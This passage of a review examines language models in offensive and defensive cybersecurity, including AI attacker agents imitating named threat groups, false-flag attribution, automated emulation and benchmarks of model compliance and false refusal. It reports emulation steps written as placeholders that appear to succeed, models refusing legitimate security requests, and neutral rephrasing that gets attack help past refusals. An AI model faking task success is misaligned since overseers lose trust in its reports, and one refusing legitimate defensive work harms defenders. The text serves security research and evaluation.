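| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 12 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
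| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise runs as compromises. They count nine of the military runs as successful defences and one as a draw, in which the attacker crashed the practice network's console.

Two of these verdicts are debatable. The team counted a network as compromised if the attacker controlled the domain (the central system that manages a network's accounts) or at least three machines reached by moving through the network. On the enterprise network, the team counted a compromise when the APT44 agent facing Opus took only two firewalls, which doesn't seem to meet either condition. On the military network, another APT44 agent took two machines, breaking through after the defender's session had ended, and the team counted this as a marginal defence. Even with both verdicts reversed, the attackers would have won nine of ten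 runs on one network and one of ten on the other.

The enterprise network contained planted weaknesses for trainees to find. Its firewalls and monitoring tools had preset passwords, and several services shared the same ones. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker used a preset password to take over the defenders' program for managing the machines, then issued its own commands through it. According to Balassone and colleagues, changing such passwords before the attack protected the network more than anything the defenders did later. Real companies make the same mistakes, but these runs can't show how often an agent would find such an easy route into a company chosen at random.

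On the military network, the firewalls confined the attackers to the outer machines in almost every run, even when an agent made more than 80,000 password guesses. The time limit may also have limited their progress. Balassone and colleagues report that an AI attacker facing no defender had earlier needed about 4 hours to take the enterprise network and 48 hours to take the military one. But they argue that longer sessions wouldn't have changed the results, because the agents had run out of workable routes and were repeating their scans.

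The winner clearly depended on the network. The team attributes this to the network's layout, but the two networks also differed in their planted weaknesses and in how long they took to attack, so the experiment can't isolate the layout's effect. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and a newer model might do better on the military network.

### What the profiles contributed

All 20 agents began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. APT29's profile called for extreme stealth over months or years, yet password guessing exposed its agent when Opus was defending the enterprise network. The agents differed only later in an attack, and mostly on the enterprise network, where they got far enough for differences to develop.

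Even these differences are less distinctive than they appear. Balassone and colleagues pick out one characteristic method each for APT28, APT29 and APT41, such as reusing a stolen password hash (a scrambled form of the password) to log in elsewhere, but their own tables list each method under at least one other profile too.

The experiment shows that an agent with a profile can break into a weakly protected network, but not whether, or how much, the profile helped. Every run included a profile, so we can't tell how many machines the agents would have taken without one.

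*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same team, allows a rough comparison. The researchers ran Opus 4.6 against the same two networks without assigning it a group.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken without a group profile | Average taken with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 | 4.6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 | 9.8 |
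| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 0.4 |

The profiles gave no visible advantage. This is weak evidence, because the earlier agents used different software and had no time limit, and there were very few runs. A better test would run the same agent against the same network many times with a full profile, with a profile that leaves out the example commands, and with no profile. The version without commands matters because it is closest to what a model provides when it only names a group and lists its techniques.

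The authors also have a commercial interest in this work. Ten of the eleven list Alias Robotics, CYBER RANGES or PurpleAILAB as an employer, and the team used PurpleAILAB's attack software for a small additional check. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. It describes alias2-mini as "strategically equivalent" to Opus as a defender because both lost on one network and held the other, but its published figures show that alias2-mini lost more than twice as many machines on the enterprise network.

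### How closely the agents matched their groups

Balassone and colleagues also measured how far the agents' behaviour matched the groups they were imitating. For each group, they listed the techniques seen on the enterprise network and checked how many appeared in MITRE's profile, either directly or through software that the group uses. This is the precision measure used for technique mapping, with the group's profile as the list of correct answers. For APT29, the team observed 41 techniques, of which 33 were in the profile:

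precision = 33 / 41 = 80%

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Also in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The other eight techniques in APT29's case lower its precision because MITRE doesn't associate them with the group. Across the five groups, most such techniques were responses to what the agents found on this network, such as taking over its monitoring program.

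Much of an 80% overlap with APT29's techniques could arise without any attempt to imitate the group. The lists of relevant techniques that Balassone and colleagues compiled for the five groups share at least 15 entries, including using valid accounts, exploiting a public-facing application and collecting files from a machine. An agent that used only those techniques would score 100% against all five groups. The published percentages compare each agent only with its own group. To show that the APT29 agent resembled APT29 in particular, the team would need to compare its 41 techniques with the other groups' profiles and with the behaviour of an agent that had no profile.

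Precision also doesn't measure what an agent failed to do. By the team's figures, the agents used between 4% and 34% of the documented techniques that the networks could support. None got in through a targeted phishing email, deployed custom malware or systematically removed traces of its activity, although several of the real groups are known for doing so. An agent that guessed passwords noisily and wrote no malware of its own would be a poor imitation of APT29.

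The technique labels are uncertain too. The team used the same language model to draft a report on each run, including the list of techniques, and a person then checked the report against the logs. Models often name techniques that a log doesn't support, as in the test by Vasan and colleagues. Human checking should have removed some of these errors, but the team doesn't say how many remained.

### Attacks that imitate another group

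An attacker who wants investigators to blame APT29 needs an accurate description of APT29. This is one of the few cases in which naming a group and listing its techniques directly gives an attacker what they want. A trial that counts successful break-ins would not measure any uplift here, because the uplift would be in misleading investigators.

Attackers imitated other groups before language models existed. In 2018, Sandworm attacked the Winter Olympics with malware containing code that pointed towards North Korea and China. Balassone and colleagues argue that agents now let anyone with access to a capable model carry out such deception. They warn that a convincing imitation could provoke action against the wrong country, because governments rely on attribution when they impose sanctions, bring criminal charges or respond diplomatically.

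However, the paper claims that the agents resembled the real groups closely enough for investigators to confuse the two. It also claims that AI-driven attacks look so alike that they "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If the second claim is right, investigators may be unable to tell who was behind an attack, but they would have little reason to blame APT29 in particular. The experiment doesn't show which claim is right, because the team never asked independent analysts to name the group from the logs.

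Careful analysts also rely on more than techniques. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *Kitten or Panda?*, used ATT&CK and Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, to study which behaviours belong to only one group. According to Ferraz and colleagues, they found that techniques alone rarely distinguish groups and that the software a group uses is often a better clue. Barbieri and colleagues' AutoSUT study compared the 132 groups for which MITRE lists at least two pieces of software and found no two with nearly identical sets. An imitator who copies only the techniques in a profile therefore leaves out the most convincing evidence. To supply it, they would need the group's malware or a good copy, and a model that names the malware doesn't provide either.

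A crude imitation might still fool someone who attributes attacks hastily or asks a model to attribute them. In Qian's experiment, one false sentence in a report changed nearly all of the models' confident attributions, which suggests that deceiving an automated system may take much less effort than reproducing a group's behaviour. If Alder Vale's staff accepted a false attribution, they could waste the first hours of an incident searching for malware the intruder never used.

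## Use in exercises and threat intelligence

Alder Vale's staff already know their own network, including which servers hold patient records and who can disable an account at night. They know much less about attackers. An accurate answer about Wizard Spider may help them more than it helps an outside criminal, because a group profile doesn't describe the target's network. The staff could use the answer to write a tabletop exercise, plan an adversary emulation or look for techniques that their detection rules miss.

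### A tabletop exercise for the hospital

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a simulated incident without touching live systems. A facilitator announces events, called injects, and the group decides how to respond to each. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes small groups working through a complex scenario under time pressure. According to the paper, such exercises are much less demanding to run than technical ones and suit people in less technical jobs too.

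Alder Vale's planner tells the model who will attend and how long they have, and asks for a scenario based on a group that attacks hospitals. The model has to choose a group, select techniques from the group's record, and turn each into something that hospital staff would notice.

| Time | Event | Decision it tests | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:10 | A billing clerk reports that an emailed invoice opened as a blank page | Does the help desk isolate her computer or close the ticket? | Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
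| 19:30 | Her account logs in to a server she has never used, while she is at home | Who may disable a colleague's account outside office hours? | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| 22:00 | A computer that has contacted an unknown server all evening starts sending it patient files | Should the hospital cut its internet connection, and with it the link to an outside laboratory? | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) |
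| 23:15 | The recent backups have gone | Which systems come back first from an older offline copy? | Inhibit System Recovery (T1490) |
| Saturday, 00:20 | Patient records won't open, and a ransom note appears | When do wards switch to paper, and do ambulances go elsewhere? | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) |
| 08:00 | A reporter calls with a sample of stolen records | Who answers, and whom must the hospital notify? | None |

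The planner should check every row against Wizard Spider's page, because a model can easily add a plausible technique that nobody has seen the group use. The last event needs no technique, since it tests how managers communicate.

The group's name matters most when the planner chooses the events. A spying group might copy research data for months without locking any files. An exercise based on that group would test whether anyone notices the copying, but the wards would not practise working on paper.

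If a cautious model replaces Wizard Spider with an invented gang but keeps all six events, the managers face the same decisions and probably learn about as much. Many real groups would also give the exercise a similar opening. Of the 152 groups in the ATT&CK version that Saha and colleagues studied, 72 used Spearphishing Attachment, and only 52 had any technique that no other group used. However, the planner can't look up an invented gang to check the events, or use it to show the hospital's board that the threat is real.

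Generic advice makes an exercise much less useful. If the model only suggests discussing "how you would respond to a cyberattack", nobody has to decide whether to disconnect the laboratory. The technique identifiers are useful mainly after the exercise, when technical staff check whether their alarms would have caught each event. Managers don't need them during the discussion.

Researchers were generating exercise scenarios from threat reports before ChatGPT existed. *AiCEF* (2022) was intended to help planners with little experience produce structured scenarios that included likely attackers and their techniques. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) cites guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that suggests at least three months for planning. A model can draft a scenario in a minute, but much of the planning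 time goes on agreeing objectives and holding meetings, which the model doesn't replace.

There is very little evidence that language models improve tabletop exercises. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) describes a browser version of a card game about incident response, in which one person plays with language-model teammates and can ask a model for hints. The four graduate students who tried it were more inclined to use it than the physical cards, but the knowledge quiz was too easy to show whether they had learned anything.

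### Generated attacks in live exercises

The best evidence on exercise quality comes from a live technical exercise in Singapore, where defenders worked on a real practice network. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used language models to find a workable series of attack steps through a network of 46 machines. The system had full access to the network and could test each step separately before combining them. In an earlier trial, two agents without that access found possible weaknesses but never moved from one machine to the next.

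Six teams of defenders each faced three scenarios over three days, two written by human experts and one generated by AEGIS. They rated each scenario for learning, engagement, believability and challenge, without knowing which came from AEGIS. On all four scales, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the AEGIS and human-written scenarios lay within 0.3 standard deviations of zero, inside the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set for calling them equivalent.

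These ratings come from 75 of the 129 participants and measure how much they felt they had learned. The human-written attacks were also much larger, compromising 11 and 28 machines, compared with 3 and 4 for the generated ones. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. It is also possible that the questionnaire couldn't detect what the richer scenarios taught. Testing how well the same defenders handled a later attack would help to settle this.

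Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for the exercise, and Tung and colleagues say their system reduces months of work to days. People still chose which generated paths to use. The team didn't test paths that imitate a particular threat group, so Alder Vale can't tell from the result whether a Wizard Spider exercise would be any better than an anonymous one.

A live exercise also needs a practice network that can be built. In *ScenarioForge*, Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) gave models 50 descriptions of practice networks to build. A leading model working directly produced at most 41 networks that could be built, even with detailed guidance. When software checked each proposed component against a catalogue of what the practice system could run, all 50 could be built, and a smaller open-weight model did equally well. This kind of check catches a server that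 doesn't exist, but it doesn't assess whether the scenario suits a hospital.

### From a threat report to an emulation run

An adversary emulation reproduces a known group's behaviour on test systems, with the owner's permission, to test whether the defences detect it. Caldera, MITRE's open-source platform for this work, sends a series of actions to a test machine and records which ones succeed. Specialists usually write the series by hand, but *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that generates it from a report.

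The model first reads the report in pieces and lists the attacker's aims, leaving out details specific to the original victim. It then writes commands based on this list and the operator's description of the test network, which includes addresses and accounts. It gives each command an ATT&CK identifier and puts the commands in order. The system loads them into Caldera and runs them. If a command fails, the software classifies the error and the model rewrites the command, for up to three rounds.

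Choi and colleagues tested the system on 11 Korea Internet & Security Agency reports about real intrusions. The reports average about 41 pages and already list techniques under ATT&CK tactics. They ran each report five times with each of four models, on up to three isolated Windows machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the reports most closely, and its runs averaged 27 steps, of which about 70% worked at first and 84% after repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88%, but its runs were half as long.

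The failures with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly badly formed commands.

| Cause of failure | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formed command | 245 | 101 |
| Missing permission or failed earlier step | 117 | 32 |
| Missing file, address or service | 31 | 19 |
| Time limit reached | 26 | 4 |
| Unclear or beyond repair | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 476 | 156 |

These counts don't quite match the reported success rates. The 55 runs contained about 1,500 steps, so 156 repairs would raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but the reported rise is almost 15.

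The experiment shows that most of the commands run, but not whether an emulation produced this way would help a defender find gaps. The instructions let the model write a placeholder, such as a command that only prints some text, when the real action is impossible. A placeholder runs without an error, so a step can appear to succeed without imitating anything the attacker did. The team had also switched off security software such as Windows Defender to test the generated steps.

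Staff need technique identifiers to compare the run with the report. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74% of the techniques in a run also appeared in the report, but the run covered only 52% of the report's techniques. Some of the missing ones had merged into other steps. Even if Alder Vale's alarms caught every step, the hospital would not have tested its defences against the techniques the run left out. Staff could not calculate either figure for a fictional attacker, because there would be no report to compare with. Generic advice would not work either, because it would contain no steps for Caldera to run.

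The system did worse on ten shorter reports, which an earlier system, AURORA, had also used. Only 33% of its steps worked at first, and 65% worked after repairs. AURORA, which mostly draws on a library of prepared actions, reached 61%. The F1 score for matching each report's techniques fell from 61% on the Korean reports to 31%. Alder Vale is more likely to have a short company blog post than a 41-page official report, so its results may be closer to the lower figures.

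Writing and repairing a run took about 3.3 minutes and cost $0.35. Choi and colleagues compare this with a MITRE library that published 14 scenarios in six years, or one every 5.1 months. But 5.1 months is the average gap between publications, not the time a specialist needs to write a scenario. The 3.3 minutes also excludes the time someone spends preparing the test machines and describing the network.

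### Finding techniques that the rules miss

Alder Vale's monitoring software applies rules to the hospital's logs and raises an alarm when one matches. To find gaps, staff list the techniques they are worried about, work out which technique each rule detects, and look for techniques with no rule. The second step is tedious because a rule describes log entries and may not mention ATT&CK at all. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) uses language models for this step because matching rules by hand to some 670 techniques and sub-techniques is slow and prone to error.

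Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = techniques with a working rule / techniques on the list

In an invented example, a model lists 12 techniques for Wizard Spider and matches rules from Alder Vale, a hospital, to 9 of them, for 75% coverage. Staff then test the rules and find that one has the wrong label and two never fire because the hospital doesn't collect the logs they need. That lowers coverage to 6 out of 12, or 50%. Later, an analyst reads the group's page and finds four more relevant techniques, none of which has a rule, so coverage falls to 6 out of 16, or 38%.

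Testing the rules revealed the first three mistakes but could not have revealed the other four, because staff only test techniques on the list. Haque and colleagues found the same problem with security controls, where techniques missed in a report led to missed protections.

A coverage check depends more on technique identifiers than the other two tasks do, because the identifiers connect the list to the rules. Alder Vale couldn't use advice like "watch for unusual logins" to find a missing rule. A small team can't cover hundreds of techniques, so it might use group names to prioritize the techniques of groups that attack hospitals. If a model invents both the group and its techniques, a coverage figure of 90% doesn't measure how well the hospital can detect its real attackers.

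Models can also write the missing detection rules. In *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026), researchers split reports about APT41 into separate attack scenarios and generated rules for each. This produced more rules than asking a language model directly, about 24 with cloud models and 28 with local models. To measure technique coverage, the team used another AI tool to label the techniques in the reports and compared them with those in the rules. A rule labeled with the right technique may still miss the attack or raise false alarms on routine administrator logins.

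Microsoft has built an agent that investigates incidents and looks for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. The agent proposes a new alert with a technique identifier and the supporting evidence. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports how the agent's detections performed over 120 days of live use and whether it could recover known alerts that its developers had hidden. The developers acknowledge that the hidden-alert test can't cover attacks that left no trace in the logs. The agent would therefore still miss some attacks at a hospital with poor logging.

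### Measured effects on analysts' work

Researchers have measured analysts' speed and accuracy mainly on everyday incident work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave some participants Microsoft's assistant and asked everyone to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and respond with guidance. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested whether an agent helped analysts sort emails users had reported as suspicious. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) covers more than 140 people investigating alerts.

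| Study | Effect on speed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, 149 novices | 26% faster | 7% more accurate |
| Bono | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails correctly identified per minute | 77% better verdicts |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 45–61% faster | 22–29% more accurate |

The novice results come from the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), which notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that participants knew whether they had it. Bono also works for Microsoft, and the Cloud Security Alliance worked with Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts. The gains may well be real, but independent teams should repeat the trials.

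Experienced staff may gain less. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial, probably Microsoft's, in which analysts were 22–26% faster overall but experts were about 26% slower on a response task. It also cites data from live operations that link AI assistance to resolving incidents about 30% faster, though organisations that adopt such tools may be faster for other reasons.

None of these trials tested a tabletop exercise, an emulation plan or a coverage check. A model that summarises an incident well would probably summarise a group profile well too, but it might choose the wrong group for a hospital. Claims that models help real defenders with these three tasks rest on little evidence. In *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) list many ways models could help defenders, but note that relatively few studies document how well they do.

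Practitioners' opinions can't fill this gap, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. One participant interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) called summaries of threat intelligence "incredibly useful" because nobody can read everything that appears each day. But in Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), at least 96% of users agreed with each favourable statement about the assistant, and they overestimated how much time it had saved them.

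It is also unclear how many analysts use language models to produce threat intelligence. In a survey by Vasan and colleagues, only 3 of 18 practitioners who routinely produce and share such intelligence used them. Analysts who have access seem to keep control of decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Singh et al., 2026) describes a ten-month study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts, who mainly asked for help understanding technical data and improving their writing.

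### Mistakes and human review

If the model's output names the wrong group, the exercise can fail even when every later step is correct. Suppose the output wrongly identifies a spying group as the main threat to hospitals of Alder Vale's size. The staff rehearse a quiet theft of research data, and base their emulation and coverage check on the same group's techniques. Everyone comes away more confident, but nobody has tried to restore patient records from the offline backup. A reviewer could catch the error before the exercise by checking the cited reports for who the victims were and when the attacks happened.

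An invented attack can also waste money. Abuadbba and colleagues warn that a model may describe an attack path that isn't feasible and lead a team to defend against it. Someone who knows the network can often spot the mistake quickly, for example because the hospital doesn't own the system the attack supposedly uses.

*CyberThreat-Eval* describes such review at Microsoft, where analysts typically spend several hours on an incident reported in one article. It tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models. When the researchers asked for profiles of threat groups, a typical weak answer linked the group WIRTE to Hamas and gave little else. The experts wanted the group's usual targets, methods and history, which an exercise planner also needs. If the model gives a correct name but a thin profile, the planner has to do most of the research, or the model may fill in the rest of the scenario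 with generic events.

Microsoft's team built a system that adds searches, checks against outside databases and expert feedback. With o3-mini, it raised the precision of technique mapping from 35% to 42%, but recall fell from 18% to 16%. Checking a model's answers can remove wrong techniques without finding missing ones, so a reviewer also has to read the original report. The system also flagged that many of the routers under attack shipped with a blank administrator password, which one expert had missed after reading several articles.

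Staff also have to review what they give the model. A good exercise or coverage check describes the hospital's weak points, such as missing alarms or a person who can't be reached on a Friday night. In the survey by Vasan and colleagues, 17 of 18 practitioners said that preventing the exposure of sensitive information was a challenge when sharing intelligence. The team also tested whether models could remove identifying details from reports. The models found nearly all of these details when told to put privacy first, but had trouble telling the attacker's servers from the victim's. Alder Vale's staff should therefore remove names and addresses before pasting anything into an outside chatbot, and have a colleague check the final scenario before sharing it with another hospital.

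## Tests of what models know and will answer

Trials that measure uplift need many volunteers, so developers and researchers more often use automated tests. These tests measure what a model knows about attacks, whether it answers a request for help, or whether its answer is correct. None includes a comparison group, so a high score does not measure uplift, though it is easily mistaken for it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on measuring uplift itself.

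Suppose an attacker asks a model 100 technical questions while trying to break into Alder Vale (all numbers here are invented). The model answers 90 of them, a compliance rate of 90%, and 54 of its answers are correct, an accuracy of 54% across all the questions. With a search engine, the attacker would have found 45 of those correct answers in about the same time. The attacker therefore gains only nine correct answers from the model, and those matter only if the break-in depended on at least one of them.

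Amazon says in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) that assessing the risk requires testing both a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer. Its two automated tests use public question sets and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. Both tests measure ability, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to help someone who admits to planning a crime.

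### MITRE's knowledge test

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents MITRE's framework for testing whether models could support attacks, with three sample benchmarks. One is the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), a multiple-choice test of offensive knowledge. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, the test's basic version has 30 questions covering 44 ATT&CK techniques. Each question describes a scenario, and details such as user names and network addresses change so that a model can't rely on having memorised the text. This is only partial protection, because the correct answer rarely depends on a user name, and a model that saw a similar question in training could reuse the reasoning.

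DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was the first to score above 90%. It correctly answered all 30 basic questions and 168 of the 183 questions (91.8%) in a longer set, on which GPT-4o scored 85.2%. The basic set is too short to separate very good models from nearly perfect ones, because a model that is right 91.8% of the time would get all 30 questions right about once in 13 attempts. The models were also weaker on some topics than their overall scores suggest, averaging below 50% on password spraying, a technique that is simple to describe.

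A multiple-choice test can't measure whether the model could answer without the options, whether it would refuse the same question from a user, or whether the user could act on the answer. The MITRE team, quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, acknowledges that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". The team's other two benchmarks therefore ask models to apply what they know.

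In one of these, models look for routes to powerful accounts in a fictional company's network, which security staff and attackers already do with a program called BloodHound. Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets, although GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) places Llama 3.1 close behind DeepSeek-R1 on the knowledge test. Even a model with a perfect score would give little uplift to an attacker who can run BloodHound. In the other benchmark, models acting as agents try to spread through a simulated network. Llama 3.1 70B finished in 8 steps and Command R+ in 34, and Cyber Security News reports that all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators.

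These models are old, and tests of general security knowledge no longer distinguish between the best models. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) compared models on two established tests and on questions from professional certification exams. It used 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, as the score of a qualified person.

| Subject of the questions | Best models' results |
|---|---|
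| General computer security | Perfect or nearly perfect |
| Cisco networking | At or above the 80% pass mark |
| Concepts in industrial control security | Many above the pass mark |
| ISA/IEC 62443, a formal standard for industrial systems | One model above the pass mark, at 81% |
| Configuring Fortinet's security products | 62.4% at most |

The comparison included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, so newer models may do better. The questions came from websites where exam candidates share them, and candidates probably share difficult or surprising questions more often. Still, the pattern is plausible, because far more has been written about general security than about one company's settings. An agent that can read the manufacturer's manual may not need to remember those settings.

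Adding more question sets may reveal little more about the models. Berriche and colleagues classified more than 95% of the questions in four of the eight benchmarks they studied as tests of knowledge rather than analysis. They also compared ten models on 23 tasks from all eight benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores. A model that did well on one task usually did well on the rest. Some of this correlation may reflect the choice of models, which ranged from small 8-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.4.

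### Requests built from ATT&CK

Meta's CyberSecEval measures whether models will help with cyberattacks when asked. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes how security professionals wrote three lists of sentence fragments for the test. One list introduces the person asking, for example as a security tester. Another sets the form of the request, such as writing code. The third describes an attacker's behaviour from ATT&CK, such as scanning a network for open services. A program combined the fragments into complete requests, and Llama-70b-chat rewrote them to be more varied and complex. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories.

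The model under test replies to every request three times. A program then searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. If it finds none, Llama-70b-chat spells out what the reply could mean for an attack, and another model, CodeLlama-13b, judges whether the reply would really help. The score is:

cyberattack helpfulness = replies judged helpful to an attacker / all replies

This score is close to a compliance rate, except that a model that agrees to help but writes useless code scores the same as one that refuses. The Code Llama models, which Meta trained for programming, scored higher than the general Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the Code Llama models were better at the tasks and may also have had less safety training, but the score can't separate these explanations.

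Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, the average was 52%. The team checked 465 replies by hand and found that the automated judgement had a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%. In other words, it rarely called a harmless reply helpful but missed about one helpful reply in six. If those figures hold for the whole test, the true average was somewhat higher:

52% × 0.94 / 0.84 = 58%

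The test did not require anyone to run the code or carry out the advice. It used single requests in English, with no follow-up questions, and did not check whether the replies could be combined into a complete attack. A model's score may therefore understate how much it helps an attacker who can paste back an error message. It may also overstate the help if the code looks convincing but does not work.

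Many of the requests also look like ordinary security work. The benchmark treats help for a self-described security tester as help for an attacker, although hospitals hire testers to do exactly these things. Models were most helpful with reconnaissance and with finding machines on a network, both of which administrators do all the time. They were least helpful with hiding from defenders and running malicious code. (The paper also concludes that models refuse more often when a request might be innocent, which is hard to reconcile with these results.)

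### The false refusal rate

A model could score a perfect 0% on this test by refusing every question about security. In Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, the team therefore added legitimate requests that a model might mistake for malicious ones, including some about defending systems. It measured how many the models refused:

false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

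The two scores need to be read together, because CodeLlama-70B was almost as reluctant to help with attacks as the best models of the time but also refused 70% of the legitimate requests. Several other models refused fewer than 15%. If Alder Vale's staff sent 40 such requests a week, a 15% rate would mean 6 refusals and a 70% rate would mean 28. The rate gives a refused request for a definition the same weight as a request refused during an attack on the hospital.

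Average helpfulness to attackers fell from 52% in the first study to 28% in the second, which Bhatt and colleagues interpret as a sign that developers were paying more attention to the problem. But the second study included newer models, such as Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, so the drop does not measure a change in the same models. The gap between the categories models helped with most and least also shrank, from 34 percentage points to 10. The next version, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), added attacks by autonomous agents and a trial with volunteers.

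### Comparing refusal rates

The figure of 28% dates from spring 2024, and a current equivalent is hard to find because other tests measure different things. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of requests for malicious code, including the CyberSecEval family. The sets contain between 100 and 12,662 requests, and some use single questions while others use long conversations or tasks for agents. They also differ in how they categorize malware and decide what counts as a refusal. The same model could therefore refuse 40% of requests on one test and 80% on another.

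It is also unclear how reliable the refusal labels are, because none of the 13 sets reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of how often several raters agree beyond chance. Many replies are neither a plain refusal nor real help. For example, a model may decline to write ransomware but then explain how ransomware chooses files. Raters who label such replies differently will report different refusal rates for the same model.

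Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models, which nearly always refused to explain harmful topics but were much more willing to write matching code. The gap between the two kinds of request ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. If other researchers confirm this, these models more often refuse the request that would help an attacker less. Textbooks explain how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works, while a working keylogger saves an attacker some effort. The average result of a test that mixes both kinds of request would hide this gap.

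### Correct answers to ordinary questions

Attackers have little reason to reveal their purpose when they ask a model for help. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks based on ATT&CK techniques, each in two versions. The "intent" version made the malicious purpose clear, for example by naming the attack technique that some faulty code was for. The "prompt" version described the same problem neutrally, as a programmer might, and sometimes added a cover story such as being a system administrator.

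The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and ran every request five times. For comparison, they included 40 openly criminal requests from another safety test, HarmBench, and a sample of 100 from CyberSecEval 2. The accuracy check covered only answers to the neutral version, because the intents left out details needed for a precise answer.

| Requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
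|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: answered | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| CyberSecEval 2 sample: answered | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Intents: answered | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Neutral prompts: answered | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Neutral prompts: answered correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

A model's compliance rate could depend heavily on the test. GPT-4 answered 13% of the HarmBench requests and 99% of the neutral prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, because the neutral prompts are dual-use. One of their examples is wiping a disk beyond recovery, which people do for privacy and attackers do to cause damage. Answering 99% of such requests is therefore not necessarily a fault.

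Models that were willing to answer were not always right. With refusals counted as wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct 59% of the time, GPT-4 53% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 37%. The researchers checked each answer by searching it for expected words or by running the script in an isolated environment. The word search could reject a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way. Checking some replies by hand suggested that the method was reasonably accurate, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

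The questions also left out two important parts of an attack, Initial Access (getting into a network) and Lateral Movement (spreading from one machine to another). Both depend heavily on the target and are hard to test with a single question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which combines estimated success rates for each ATT&CK tactic, lists both among the five tactics through which AI most affects an attack's chance of success, though the pattern varied between scenarios and Initial Access sometimes had a negative effect. A model could therefore get better at all 100 questions without becoming more useful at these stages, or the reverse.

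The accuracy of 33% to 55% is now out of date. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collects newer results on harder tasks, in which models find or exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on CVE-Bench on the first attempt and 83.6% on CyberGym. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored about 70% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% in the two-hour version and 35% in the six-hour version. These tests are much closer to hands-on hacking than the 100 questions, and they show that models have become far more capable. But they have no comparison group either, and they don't cover the everyday help that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted to measure.

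### Why the authors judged the risk moderate
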